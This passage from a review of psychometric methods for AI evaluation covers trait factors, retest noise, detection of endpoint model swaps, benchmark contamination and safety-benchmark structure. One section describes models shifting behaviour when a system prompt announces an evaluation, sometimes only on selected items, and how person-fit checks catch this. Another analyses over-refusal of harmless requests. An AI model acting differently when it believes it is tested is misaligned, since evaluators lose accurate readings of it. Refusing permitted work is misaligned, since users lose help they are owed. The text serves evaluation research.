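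Language models may still have general abilities. Perhaps large models have some machinery for reasoning that they use across many tasks, and better machinery raises all their scores. Separate skills, as Thomson proposed, and a single shared mechanism can produce the same table of correlations, so researchers need other evidence to choose between the two explanations.

### Predicting new tests

Defenders of the common factor can reply that it doesn't have to be a mechanism to be useful. Ruan and others, for example, successfully forecast performance on complex tasks that were not among the seven benchmarks they used to derive their components. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests adapted from neuropsychology: pattern puzzles, a search task that requires keeping track of hidden tokens, and a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning. The models' combined score on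 these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on 11 standard benchmarks. Single-number summaries such as the Epoch Capabilities Index depend on scores correlating across tests in this way.

A model's general score can predict its result on a new test even if the factor only reflects size and training, as long as the new test depends on them in a similar way. It can also do so if Thomson was right that tests draw on many separate skills, because a new test will share many of those skills with the old ones. An evaluator therefore has good reason to look at the general score when guessing how a model will do on an unfamiliar benchmark, whatever the factor turns out to be.

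The guess will be much more useful in a broad pool than among similar models. In the example with V = 4 and V = 0.25, suppose an evaluator knows every model's f exactly and uses it to predict which of two randomly chosen models will score higher on a new test of the same kind. The evaluator will be right about 85% of the time in the pool that runs from small to frontier models, but only about 65% of the time among frontier models. The typical error in each predicted score is the same in both pools, but frontier models differ less in f, so the errors more often reverse the predicted order.

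Some tests may hardly depend on the common factor. When Haznitrama and colleagues presented the pattern puzzles as images, scores correlated at only 0.09 with the general benchmark average. They correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI 2, another test of abstract visual patterns, though only six models had results on both. These samples are too small for precise estimates. With ten models, the 95% interval is about −0.57 to 0.68 for a correlation of 0.09 and about 0.50 to 0.97 for one of 0.86. The contrast is still a reason to check whether scores on a new test correlate with the factor before relying on it. Hazard tests especially need this check because, as Kearns acknowledges, BIG-Bench Hard contains no tests of safety.

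Success at predicting new tests is also weak evidence of what will happen when a developer changes a model. In the mathematics and law example, the two scores correlate at 0.83, so an evaluator could make a reasonable guess at a version's mathematics score from its law score. If the developer then tuned that version further for law, its mathematics score would fall, even though the evaluator would expect it to rise.

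## Do traits and scales hold still as models are replaced?

A trait estimate describes an AI model at the time of testing. Relying on it later requires three kinds of stability. A given version of the model has to give similar results when retested. The provider has to keep the same model under the same product name. The test items also have to keep their difficulty and discrimination for later models, or old and new trait levels will not share a scale. Each of these can fail without the others. A provider may replace a model that had behaved consistently, and a scale may drift as new models are tested even if the existing ones don't change.

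### Testing one version again

A model's results vary when it retakes a test, even if its weights are frozen and the evaluator starts a new conversation each time. Under those conditions the model, unlike a person, carries over no memory, practice or fatigue from earlier attempts.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, gave 40 configurations of two small open models the same 180 prompts twice to test whether they decline resources or access that a task does not require. The share of acceptable answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points between the two runs, in no consistent direction. Scores for one unmodified model also differed by up to 3 points between servers, so a change of that size on this test is not evidence that a model has changed. For a set of 35 harmful requests, Kaplan could reliably detect only changes of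 11 to 23 points.

Outside evaluators can't prevent this variation. According to *ReasonBENCH* (2025), most providers either give users no control over the random seed or don't keep outputs reproducible when their infrastructure changes. Evaluators can average over repeated runs, but the benefit is limited. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports intraclass correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 for models on a programming benchmark, which means that a model's repeated runs on one problem usually agree closely. By the same design-effect formula that applies to related models, even unlimited reruns are therefore equivalent to single runs on only 1.05 to 1.7 times as many problems.

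Rerunning an evaluation matters more when comparing models. When two models answer the same questions, much of the variation due to the choice of questions cancels out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that the randomness in the models' answers is then typically the larger source of error. This also applies when an evaluator checks whether a model has changed since last month.

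The evaluator also has to keep the configuration the same between tests. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason before it answers, on medical advice of which 75% was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, it gave acceptable answers only 1.2 percentage points less often than a version trained on correct advice, a difference within the noise. With reasoning off, the gap was 30.4 points. The weights were the same in both tests, so someone who retested only with reasoning on would have found a stable and reassuring trait.

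### Asking the same thing in other words

Rerunning a test can't reveal an error that recurs every time, such as the effect of a question's wording. *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* (Jo and Wilson, 2025) compared seven open models' scores on the original wording of eight tasks with their average scores over many rewordings. In 38 of the 56 comparisons, the original wording gave a systematically different score, by up to 15 percentage points in either direction. The direction varied from model to model, so the choice of wording can change the models' ranking.

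In Jo and Wilson's simplest model, the result on question i is

result = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + noise

where θᵢ is now the model's true accuracy on that question and s(xᵢ) is the effect of the wording xᵢ. If the test has only one wording, the data can't separate the two. Adding 0.1 to θᵢ and subtracting 0.1 from s(xᵢ) predicts exactly the same results. Jo and Wilson therefore average over rewordings and assume that the wording effects average to zero. This is reasonable if the rewordings resemble what users would write, but less so if one language model wrote them all in its own style.

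Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, shows that repeatability can establish little. Contreras wrote 300 items about habits such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers, and asked 25 models from 17 developers to describe themselves. Each model answered every item 30 times, in a new conversation each time. A factor analysis gave five factors, and the models' scores on them correlated at 0.965 or more across runs, which is more consistent than most personality tests for people.

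Contreras then gave the models ordinary open-ended prompts and had 151 people rate a sample of the responses for the same five traits. On average, the models' self-descriptions correlated with the ratings at only 0.09. The human ratings correlated at 0.51 with those of AI judges, so the raters were not simply guessing. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but the raters rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average. Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, though its 95% interval ran from −0.18 to 0.70.

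Contreras collected models' self-descriptions of the same habits using direct statements ("I tend to...") and short scenarios, and the two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders (the average correlation was −0.07). A model can describe itself the same way thirty times because it has learned a fixed self-description. With 25 models and 20 prompts, the study can't rule out a moderate relation for any single trait, but it is good evidence that a score can correlate highly between reruns without measuring behaviour.

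### When the model behind a name changes

Most users reach a commercial model through an endpoint, an address to which they send prompts. The provider can change the system behind that endpoint without changing its name. Kaplan describes a study in which Kirgis and others tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart. The name was the same both times, but the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

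Fonseca Rivera and colleagues propose two ways to detect such changes from the outside. One is to give the endpoint 40 items, estimate its trait level and compare the result with an earlier estimate. They flag a change if the shift is larger than the smallest gap that 40 items can resolve at that trait level. They work out this gap from how easily the test confuses one model in their pool with another.

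One test of the check used a system prompt to change models' behaviour by announcing an evaluation and asking for maximum caution. When the prompt affected every item, the median trait estimate rose by 1.69 and the check caught 84% of runs. When it affected only one category of harm, or only items with a trigger phrase, the shift was just 0.24 to 0.35. A rough calculation shows why a 40-item test would miss a shift that small. If each item has discrimination a = 1.5 and a difficulty close to the model's trait level, the standard error is about 0.21, and two such tests must differ by more than about 0.58 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

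The test for these selective changes was a person-fit statistic, which flags improbable response patterns, such as failing easy items while passing hard ones. It flagged 80% to 100% of the selective runs, depending on the prompt, at a threshold that also flags 10% of unaltered models. If five of 100 endpoints were behaving selectively, an auditor who checked them all would catch four or five of the five and wrongly flag nine or ten others. The 10% false-positive rate applies only to person-fit, since the ability check has its own threshold.

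The ability check looks even better at detecting a swap of one model for another. Among the 8,911 pairs from 134 models, a 40-item test could tell 99.5% apart on at least one of the eight benchmarks. But using eight benchmarks also raises the risk of a false alarm. If each check had a 5% false-alarm rate and the checks were independent, 34% of unchanged endpoints would fail at least one. Real replacements are also likely to be harder to detect than swaps between random pairs, since providers will often replace a model with a closely related one. Of the 41 pairs that the test could not tell apart, 24 were versions or sizes of a model from one company.

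Their other method, fingerprinting, compares an endpoint's individual answers with stored answers from the model it is supposed to serve. This is much more sensitive, because two models with the same trait level can pass different items. The 41 inseparable pairs disagreed on a median of 1,052 items, and every pair disagreed on at least 284. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues retested 16 endpoints on 500 items each and correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. They also declined to separate two catalogue entries that agreed with each other more closely than either agreed with its own earlier answers. These were probably the same model under two names.

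The false-alarm rate of a fingerprint depends on how much an unchanged endpoint's results differ between runs. The median difference was 2.8% of items on one benchmark and 25% on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness whose automatic scorer is sensitive to small changes in wording. A 10% threshold would therefore rarely cause a false alarm on the first benchmark but would cause one for most unchanged endpoints on TruthfulQA. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that one endpoint's TruthfulQA results differed on 33.6% of items after two months, against 2.0% expected from resampling. That suggests a real change, but the evidence depends heavily on the 2.0% estimate, which is far below the 25% median for the same scorer.

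Neither method shows what the provider changed, because a new system prompt or cheaper hardware could produce the same alarm as new weights. This hardly matters for a trait scale, because the endpoint is a new examinee either way and needs a new row in the response matrix.

### Items that become easier

In psychometrics, parameter drift is a change in an item's difficulty or discrimination over time. With AI models, the obvious cause is that the item, or something very like it, enters the training data. The item is then easier for later models than it was for earlier models with the same trait level.

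Suppose a test has 25 items with discrimination a = 1.5 and difficulty b = 0.5, and 10 of them have leaked, which lowers their difficulty for new models to −0.5. A new model at θ = 0 will pass about 11.6 items on average instead of 8. An evaluator who still uses the old difficulties will estimate the model's trait level at about 0.4. This error makes the model look more dangerous than it is if the trait is skill at cyberattack, and safer than it is if the trait is readiness to refuse harmful requests.

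The natural way to look for drift is to test each item for differential item functioning between models that could have seen it and models that could not. Xiao and Cheng (2026) tried this in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, using release dates to decide which models could have seen a benchmark. In a matrix of 12 models, every model could have seen 9 of the 11 benchmarks, which left no unexposed models for comparison. In another matrix, of 69 models, the few unexposed ones were old and weak, so exposure was hard to separate from ability. The estimated effect of exposure on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, was 1.72 or −0.78 depending on how they averaged the items.

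They then compared each model's results on the original items and on paraphrases of them. A model that has memorised the original should do worse on the paraphrase, whereas a model with the skill should do about equally well on both. Paraphrasing made some items harder for every model, so they subtracted the gap for an uncontaminated model. They checked the method on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test items. These models gained 18.7 percentage points on the original wording from ordinary leakage, while models trained only on legitimate material showed almost no gain.

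Among 47 public models on four benchmarks, the rankings from original and paraphrased items correlated at 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Contamination therefore seems to have hardly affected comparisons among these models, which included successive generations such as Llama 2 and Llama 3. This supports the use of scales built on public tests, at least for ranking.

Xiao and Cheng's study is less reassuring about the distance between generations than about rankings. Their method can't detect contamination that affects every model equally, and rankings can stay the same despite a good deal of drift. Suppose the best old model is at θ = 1.0 and three new models are at 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. If leaked items add 0.5 to each new model's estimate, the order stays the same, but the apparent gap between the old model and the best new one grows from 1.0 to 1.5. The models in the study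 are also old by now, and Xiao and Cheng warn that their method may miss contamination in models trained with reinforcement learning to reason.

### Anchor items and retired models

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that their item parameters are specific to their own pool and that future models will need a new calibration. A new calibration has its own zero and unit, so an evaluator has to link it to the old one. Evaluators usually do this by including some old items, called anchor items, in the new test and shifting the new scale until the anchors' average difficulty matches its old value.

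If 4 of 20 anchor items have become 1 unit easier for the new models, the scale shifts by 0.2 units, and every new model appears that much more able than it is. If the same thing happens in each of five generations, the error reaches 1.0. Random linking errors partly cancel over time, but these errors all go in the same direction because items leak into training data and stay there.

Evaluators therefore have good reason to keep anchor items secret, but they can't do so completely. Testing a hosted model means sending the items to its provider, and a long-lived anchor is sent to many providers. Rechecking the anchors helps when only some have drifted. In a process psychometricians call purification, the analyst removes the anchors that function differently from the rest, estimates the trait levels again and repeats until the remaining anchors function alike. But if all 20 anchors have become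 easier by the same amount, none stands out for removal.

An anchor item that never leaked can still have a wrong answer key. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, point out that developers seldom revisit a benchmark's key after release and often copy its mistakes into later benchmarks. Using answers from 114 models, they looked for items on which stronger models were more likely to be marked wrong. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had a wrong key, according to reference labels that an AI model compiled from several strong models' judgments. If used as an anchor, such an item would seem to get harder with each generation, making new models look weaker than they are.

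Land and Bikel also found a model that agreed with these wrong answer keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have trained on the benchmarks' answers, or its developer may have tuned it too closely to those tests. Wrong keys can help detect leaked answers, though they aren't useful for linking scales.

Evaluators can use old models to detect drift even when every anchor item has leaked. They write new items and give them to models whose weights were frozen before the items existed. Those models can't have trained on the new items, and their trait levels on the old scale are known, so the evaluators can use their answers to place the new items on that scale. They then give the new items to a new model before the items can leak. If the new model scores 1.4 on the old items but 0.9 on the new ones, leakage is a likely explanation.

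This chain breaks when a provider withdraws a commercial model, because evaluators can still read its old results but can't give it new items. Models with public weights remain available, but calibrating the items takes dozens of models, including some strong enough to pass the hardest items, which are the most useful for new frontier models. Otherwise harmless practices add to the problem. Truong and colleagues note that developers routinely release new versions without calibrating them against their predecessors, and that evaluators do not rerun benchmarks on old models.

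### Ability as a path over time

Truong and colleagues account for change by including it in the measurement model. They call the usual approach static measurement, because it estimates a single number θ for each examinee. In dynamic measurement, the evaluator estimates a path θ(t) over time t. Psychometricians already do this for people, for instance when they test patients every six months.

Their main AI example is GPT-3.5 on a safety benchmark:

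| Date given for the version | Estimated safety trait level |
|---|---|
| 25 January 2023 | −0.63 |
| 1 March 2023 | 0.79 |
| 13 June 2023 | 0.99 |
| 6 November 2023 | 0.02 |

They conclude that safety rose until June and then fell sharply, which a single test would have missed. But the first date is probably a year too early, because OpenAI released the GPT-3.5 version labelled 0125 in January 2024. In that case, safety rose slightly and then fell twice, ending at its lowest point. Safety fell in November either way, so the example still supports repeated testing.

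This path describes a product name, and each version under that name has a constant trait level as long as its weights and configuration stay the same. Truong and colleagues' approach therefore works well for changing endpoints. It works less well when a developer replaces one model with another of a different design, because it is unclear whether the two are the same examinee.

The data requirements depend on how often the evaluator can test. With many items at each date, the evaluator can estimate θ separately each time and trace the path between the estimates. Testing only before and after an update shows only the net change. With only a few items at irregular dates, the evaluator has to assume that θ changes smoothly and use results from neighbouring dates to estimate it.

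It is risky to assume that an AI model's trait level changes smoothly. Suppose an evaluator knows that a model was at 0.99 in June and expects changes by November to have a standard deviation of 0.2. A test of 20 items, each with a = 1.5 and a difficulty close to the model's trait level, then gives an estimate of 0.02 with a standard error of about 0.3. The combined estimate is about 0.69, so the evaluator would report a fall of 0.3, while the test alone gives a fall of 0.97. If 200 such items gave the same test estimate, the combined estimate would be about 0.20. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that model updates can produce sudden jumps and that detecting them from answers alone is an open problem.

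Dynamic measurement of people has to separate learning during a test from change between tests. This is easier with a model whose weights are frozen. If testers present each item in a new conversation without feedback, the model can't learn from earlier items, and any change between dates must come from the model, its configuration or the testing procedure.

Parameter drift is the harder problem. If item difficulties can change along with model abilities, the scale's zero point is arbitrary at every date. A rise in estimated ability could mean that models are improving or that the items are leaking into training data, and testing more often on the same items can't show which. Truong and colleagues list the calibration of items over time as an open problem. They also exclude safety evaluation from their framework because the right response to a safety prompt depends on context and values,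 although their GPT-3.5 example comes from a safety benchmark.

Evaluators could at least rerun a few frozen models on every test date. If a frozen model's score moved by more than its usual variation, the judge, the tools or the servers must have changed. Rerunning frozen models wouldn't show whether newer models had trained on the items, so evaluators would still need new items, which the frozen models could help calibrate.

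## What have trait models found in safety tests?

The common factors described so far came mostly from capability tests, where a correct answer is always a good result. Safety tests are less consistent, because a refusal is a pass on some and a failure on others. Two studies from 2026 give the fullest evidence about which traits these tests measure. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared eight safety benchmarks, and Stewart and colleagues examined one of the eight, HarmBench, item by item. Both groups concluded that one trait is not enough to explain the results. But HarmBench looks like a good measure of a single trait in the first study and a mixture of several in the second.

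### Three factors across eight benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran a factor analysis of trait levels in 134 AI models. One factor explained 47% of the variance but fitted badly, with an RMSEA of 0.32 (analysts usually want less than 0.06). Two factors explained 69%. Three explained 77% and raised the CFI, another measure of fit, to 0.97, above the conventional threshold of 0.95. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

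| Benchmark | Intended subject | Scoring method | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language-model judge | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language-model judge | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Language-model judge | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests | Language-model judge | Refusal strictness, reversed |
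| TruthfulQA | Truthful answers | Text-similarity scorer | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | String matching | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Contextual harm | String matching | Contextual harm |

The evidence for three factors is weaker than the model's fit suggests. Eight benchmarks give 28 correlations, and a three-factor model has 21 free parameters to reproduce them, so a high CFI is not surprising. Even so, the RMSEA never met the usual cutoff. The researchers also compared the factors with those in random data, and one version of this check supported three factors while another supported two.

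Fonseca Rivera and colleagues then fitted multidimensional IRT models directly to 5,055 items. The two-dimensional model scored best on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters heavily. Adding a third dimension further improved predictions for held-out AI models, and adding a fourth helped much less. They treat "at least two" dimensions as the robust conclusion. Two of their three factors depend on only two benchmarks each, so dropping a single benchmark could eliminate either factor.

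The trait names are also uncertain. Do-Not-Answer tests refusal but falls under truthfulness, and AdvBench falls under contextual harm even though its requests come with no context. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues named the traits by inspecting which benchmarks grouped together, and they say the names need more validation.

This grouping may instead reflect how the benchmarks are scored. The two benchmarks under contextual harm are the only ones that use string matching, which looks for set phrases in the answer, while the four under refusal strictness use language models as judges. If some models decline requests in unusual words, string matching will misclassify their answers on both contextual harm benchmarks, and the scores will correlate for that reason alone.

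Scoring can affect which items group together. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, found that items in reasoning tests grouped partly by which answer was correct, and that this grouping was stronger when the scorer compared option labels instead of the options' text. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' item-level analysis can't rule out a scoring effect, because it used the same scores. Someone could test for one by rescoring the existing AdvBench answers with a language-model judge and checking whether AdvBench then groups more closely with HarmBench.

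### Strictness and over-refusal

Refusal strictness is the best supported of the three factors. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench trait levels correlate at 0.89, so the two benchmarks rank models similarly. Both correlate negatively with OR-Bench-Hard (between −0.67 and −0.77), which means that models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often.

A simple model shows what such a correlation implies. Let s be a model's general readiness to refuse, and let d be its skill at telling harmful requests from harmless ones:

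score on harmful requests = d + s

score on harmless requests = d − s

If s and d vary independently across the model pool, the two scores correlate at

(Var d − Var s) / (Var d + Var s)

A correlation of −0.7 means that the models' readiness to refuse varies almost six times as much as their skill at telling the requests apart. The trade-off therefore depends on how the models in the pool differ, and developers could weaken it by improving that skill.

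In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured how often 21 open models refused harmless requests and how often they gave harmful answers to toxic ones. The correlation between the two rates was −0.03, whereas a trade-off would make it clearly negative. They conclude that a model's refusal rate carries essentially no information about how it handles harmful requests.

That result depends heavily on one model. Airavata-7B refused 40.7% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench, nearly four times the next highest rate, but also gave harmful answers to 11.7% of the toxic ones. Leaving Airavata-7B out of Al Hasan and Biswas's published OR-Bench results changes the correlation to about −0.38.

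Disagreement between judges may hide more of the trade-off. Al Hasan and Biswas compared two language-model judges and found that the over-refusal rates they assigned correlated at 0.99, but the harmful-compliance rates at only 0.36. If that disagreement were random error, a true correlation of −0.7 between the two rates would appear as about −0.42. The two studies may therefore conflict less than they appear to, though 21 models are too few to settle the question.

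Al Hasan and Biswas show that a model can keep both error rates low. Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of harmless requests and gave harmful answers to 0.2% of toxic ones, so it would have a high d in the simple model above.

An average safety score can't reliably identify such a model. Five of the eight benchmarks in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' suite reward refusing harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would average at least 62.5%, provided the judges recognised its refusals. Averaging also cancels out some of the information in the individual benchmarks. Using 25 randomly chosen items, the researchers could recover the models' ranking on the eight-benchmark average with a rank correlation of 0.65. When they reversed the scoring of OR-Bench-Hard, so that every refusal test rewarded refusing, the correlation rose to 0.82. The reversed score is easier to estimate, but it measures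 strictness rather than safety because it rewards over-refusal.

### HarmBench item by item

Stewart and colleagues started with HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard that averages the results of five benchmarks. Four of them might measure what the researchers call harmful refusal, a model's tendency to refuse dangerous or prohibited requests. The 81 models they analyzed had average pass rates of 0.92 to 0.94 on three of these: Anthropic Red Team, SimpleSafetyTests and the harmful half of XSTest. With pass rates this high, these benchmarks could hardly separate the models. Only HarmBench, with an average pass rate of 0.67, had enough variation for an item-level analysis.

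HarmBench has three types of text item. A standard item is a direct harmful request. A contextual item adds background material, such as a profile of a voter to whom the model is asked to write a misleading email. A copyright item asks for protected text. Stewart and colleagues removed two items, which left 199 standard, 99 contextual and 100 copyright items.

If harmful refusal were one trait, a single dimension should predict the answers about as well as several. These are the average log-losses on hidden answers over five random splits:

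| Fitted model | Log-loss | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Best single dimension | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three dimensions, one per item type | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven dimensions, one per subject area | 0.255 | 77% |

The three-dimension model beat the single-dimension models in all five splits. Stewart and colleagues prefer it to the seven-dimension model, which requires over 300 more parameters for a tiny gain. The best single-dimension model was the three-parameter one, which includes a floor that gives even a very permissive AI model some chance of passing. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also found that such a floor helped on HarmBench, but not on the other benchmarks they tested, and they suggest lenient judging as a cause.

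Copyright items account for much of the separation between dimensions. The standard and contextual dimensions correlate at 0.785, while copyright correlates with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues sensibly suggest that the correlations are lower because whether a model reproduces a protected text depends largely on whether it memorised that text in training, so a model can pass a copyright item without any inclination to refuse.

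They therefore repeated the comparison without the copyright items. Two dimensions again predicted better than one in every split, with a log-loss of 0.278 against 0.293. The difference is small, equivalent to raising the typical probability assigned to the observed result from 75% to 76%. The comparison also used only the two-parameter model, which has no floor. On the full set, adding a floor to the one-dimensional model lowered its log-loss by 0.148, about ten times the difference here, so one dimension with a floor might have done as well as two.

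Shared ancestry among the models could also explain some of the gap. There is a strong case for separating copyright from the rest but a much weaker one for separating standard from contextual requests. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that the weaker case does not establish two distinct traits.

### Matching models from different developers

Stewart and colleagues also tested whether HarmBench items work in the same way for OpenAI's 21 models and Anthropic's 11. They sorted the models into three bands by estimated refusal level and compared pass rates within each band. For each item, this gives a combined odds ratio:

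α = Σₛ (AₛDₛ / Nₛ) / Σₛ (BₛCₛ / Nₛ)

In band s, Aₛ and Bₛ are the numbers of OpenAI models that pass and fail, Cₛ and Dₛ are the corresponding numbers for Anthropic models, and Nₛ is the total number of models. If matched models do equally well on the item, α should be close to 1.

Each band contains so few models that a single response can change the odds ratio substantially. If six of seven OpenAI models and two of four Anthropic models in a band pass an item, the odds ratio is (6 × 2) / (1 × 2) = 6. If one more Anthropic model had passed, it would be 2. To allow for chance, the researchers simulated 5,000 response matrices with no developer differences and recorded the most extreme result in each. They flagged an item only if its result was more extreme than 95% of these.

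When they matched models on a single HarmBench trait, 13 items exceeded this threshold. When they matched models separately on standard, contextual and copyright traits, only one item did. They flagged no items when comparing closed models with open ones, although closed models passed 78% of items on average and open models passed 51%.

The fall from 13 to 1 overstates the improvement because the threshold is so strict. Stewart and colleagues also report results for a looser threshold, which about 20 items (5%) would exceed by chance. It was exceeded by 94 items with a single trait and 50 with three separate traits. Matching by item type removed many of the differences between the developers, but apparently not all of them.

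Scoring different types of request separately can also hide differences that matter. Suppose developer A's models are at 1 on a trait for standard harmful requests and 0 on a trait for copyright requests, while developer B's are the other way round. On a single scale, both might be at 0.5. If a standard item has discrimination 1.5 and difficulty 0.5, A's models pass it 68% of the time and B's 32%, so an analyst who matches them on the single scale will find a difference on that item. Once the analyst scores the two types separately, A's higher trait level on standard requests explains the difference and the item looks fair, even though A's models still refuse more standard harmful requests than B's do.

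Stewart and colleagues warn that each separate trait estimate in their own result comes from the items under test, so it can absorb real differences between developers in that area. An evaluator who wants to know which developer's models are more willing to help with an attack needs to compare trait levels as well as count the flagged items.

Stewart and colleagues also acknowledge that models from the same developer share training. The simulations treated every model as an independent examinee, which could have inflated the original 13.

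### Why HarmBench looks different in the two studies

The main reason is that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues gave each AI model one HarmBench trait level before they ran the factor analysis, so the analysis couldn't detect any split between types of item. Their result shows that HarmBench and SORRY-Bench totals rise and fall together, but not that all HarmBench items measure one thing.

A test that measures a mixture of traits can correlate very highly with a purer test. Suppose HarmBench's total score were half standard, a quarter contextual and a quarter copyright, with equal variation in each trait and the correlations between traits that Stewart and colleagues estimated. The total would correlate at about 0.93 with a perfect measure of the standard trait alone. So a correlation of 0.89 with SORRY-Bench is quite compatible with HarmBench having three dimensions.

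The two groups probably used different items as well. HarmBench has 400 text items: 200 standard, 100 contextual and 100 copyright. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 296, of which 196 were standard. The other 100 were probably the contextual items, though they could have been copyright items or a mix. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, scores copyright items separately by checking for the protected text, so a study that uses one language-model judge would have reason to omit them. If Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did omit them, their study lacked the items that split most clearly from the rest in the other study.

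The judges differed too. Stewart and colleagues used HELM Safety's scores, which average the ratings of two language models on a five-point scale, and counted an answer as a pass only if both gave it full marks. A refusal followed by partial help could easily fail under that rule and pass under a more lenient judge. The choice of judge can change results a great deal. In Al Hasan and Biswas's study, one judge rated 0.11% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers harmful, and the other rated 1.12% harmful.

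The model pools also differ, though this probably matters less. HELM Safety's pool runs from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.1 and includes some systems twice, for example with and without a safety filter. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' full pool of 192 includes 36 Qwen models. Either pool could give extra weight to one developer's way of handling a particular type of request.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues have released their data, which other researchers could use to distinguish between some of these explanations. If one dimension predicts the HarmBench answers almost as well as two, the copyright items are the likely cause of the disagreement. If two dimensions predict them clearly better, including for whole families held out of the analysis, standard and contextual requests probably involve different traits.

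### Adaptive tests of safety

If HarmBench mixes several traits, choosing items by a single trait might work poorly. Spagliardi and colleagues tested adaptive item selection on six safety benchmarks. They repeatedly held out ten models at random, calibrated the items on the rest, and checked how well a short test recovered the ten models' ranking on the full benchmark.

| Benchmark | Total items | Items in short test | Rank correlation, adaptive | Rank correlation, random |
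|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP-Bio | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

On AIR-Bench, a test of 314 narrow categories of risk, six adaptively chosen items recovered the ranking about as well as the researchers required, with 99.9% fewer items than the full test. But most of that reduction doesn't require a trait model. A random set of 38 items, 0.7% of the benchmark, scored 0.93 at recovering the ranking.

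Random selection did slightly better than adaptive selection on HarmBench. Spagliardi and colleagues suggest this is because models differ little on this benchmark, but it was the only one of the four refusal tests on which Stewart and colleagues' models differed much. Another possible reason is that an adaptive test selects items that discriminate well on the main trait, so it might include few copyright questions. These make up a quarter of the full score, and a random set would include them in roughly that proportion. This explanation would fit Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' finding that ten adaptive items beat ten random ones on HarmBench, if their version left copyright out. It is only a guess, because the two studies differ in other ways.

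On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, selecting items adaptively did much worse than selecting them at random. Only 29 models took the test, so each calibration used 19 models to estimate two parameters for each of 11,435 items. The adaptive test probably selected many items whose discrimination estimates were far too high.

Spagliardi and colleagues also found usable differences on a benchmark that Stewart and colleagues set aside as saturated. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95, yet their trait levels ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Some of these differences are certainly real, because on 1,000 items a score of 0.957 means 43 failures and a score of 0.999 means one.

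But the distances are hard to believe. When estimating trait levels, Spagliardi and colleagues assumed a standard bell curve, which would put fewer than one model in a billion above 6. SimpleSafetyTests has only 100 items, so the gap between 0.96 and 0.99 is three answers, and even the order of the safest models is uncertain.

### Refusal, truthfulness and dangerous capability

These studies give good evidence that AI models differ consistently in how readily they refuse requests, but less evidence about truthfulness. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.01) between their truthfulness and refusal factors, so a model that refuses readily is not necessarily truthful. But the truthfulness factor is based on two benchmarks. One tests refusal, and the other uses a scorer whose results often change when the same model retakes the test. TruthfulQA's questions invite popular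 misconceptions, and a model may get one wrong because it lacks the knowledge to answer correctly, which is different from stating something it has the knowledge to reject.

Neither of the two main studies measured dangerous capability. Mazeika and colleagues designed HarmBench to keep capability out of the score as far as possible. A model that tries to write a keylogger, a program that secretly records what someone types, fails the item even if the code doesn't work, and a model that refuses passes even if it could have written an excellent one. They also found no relation between size and resistance to harmful requests among the 33 models they tested, whereas size predicts scores on most capability tests. An evaluator should not use refusal strictness to guess what a model could do for someone who got past its refusals.

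Copyright items are a partial exception, because a model can't reproduce a protected text it can't recall. A less capable model may pass these items only because it doesn't remember the text, which further weakens HarmBench as a measure of refusal.

Spagliardi and colleagues included one test of hazardous knowledge, WMDP-Bio, which asks multiple-choice questions about biology that could be relevant to weapons. To treat it like the other benchmarks, they counted an incorrect answer as safe, so high "safety ability" on this test means little knowledge. A model that guessed at random on four-option questions would appear safe 75% of the time. With its sign reversed, the trait is closer to dangerous capability than refusal is, but knowing the answers is only part of being able to help someone build a weapon. The researchers also had results from only 29 models and fitted this benchmark separately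 from the others, so they did not estimate how hazardous knowledge relates to refusal.

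## Can hazard results from different developers be put on one scale?

HarmBench is public, so anyone can test any AI model on it. Developers often test dangerous capabilities on private tasks instead, and each reports results mainly for its own models. If developer A's model passes 69% of A's cyberattack tasks and developer B's passes 62% of B's, nobody can tell from those figures which model is more capable, because A's tasks may be easier.

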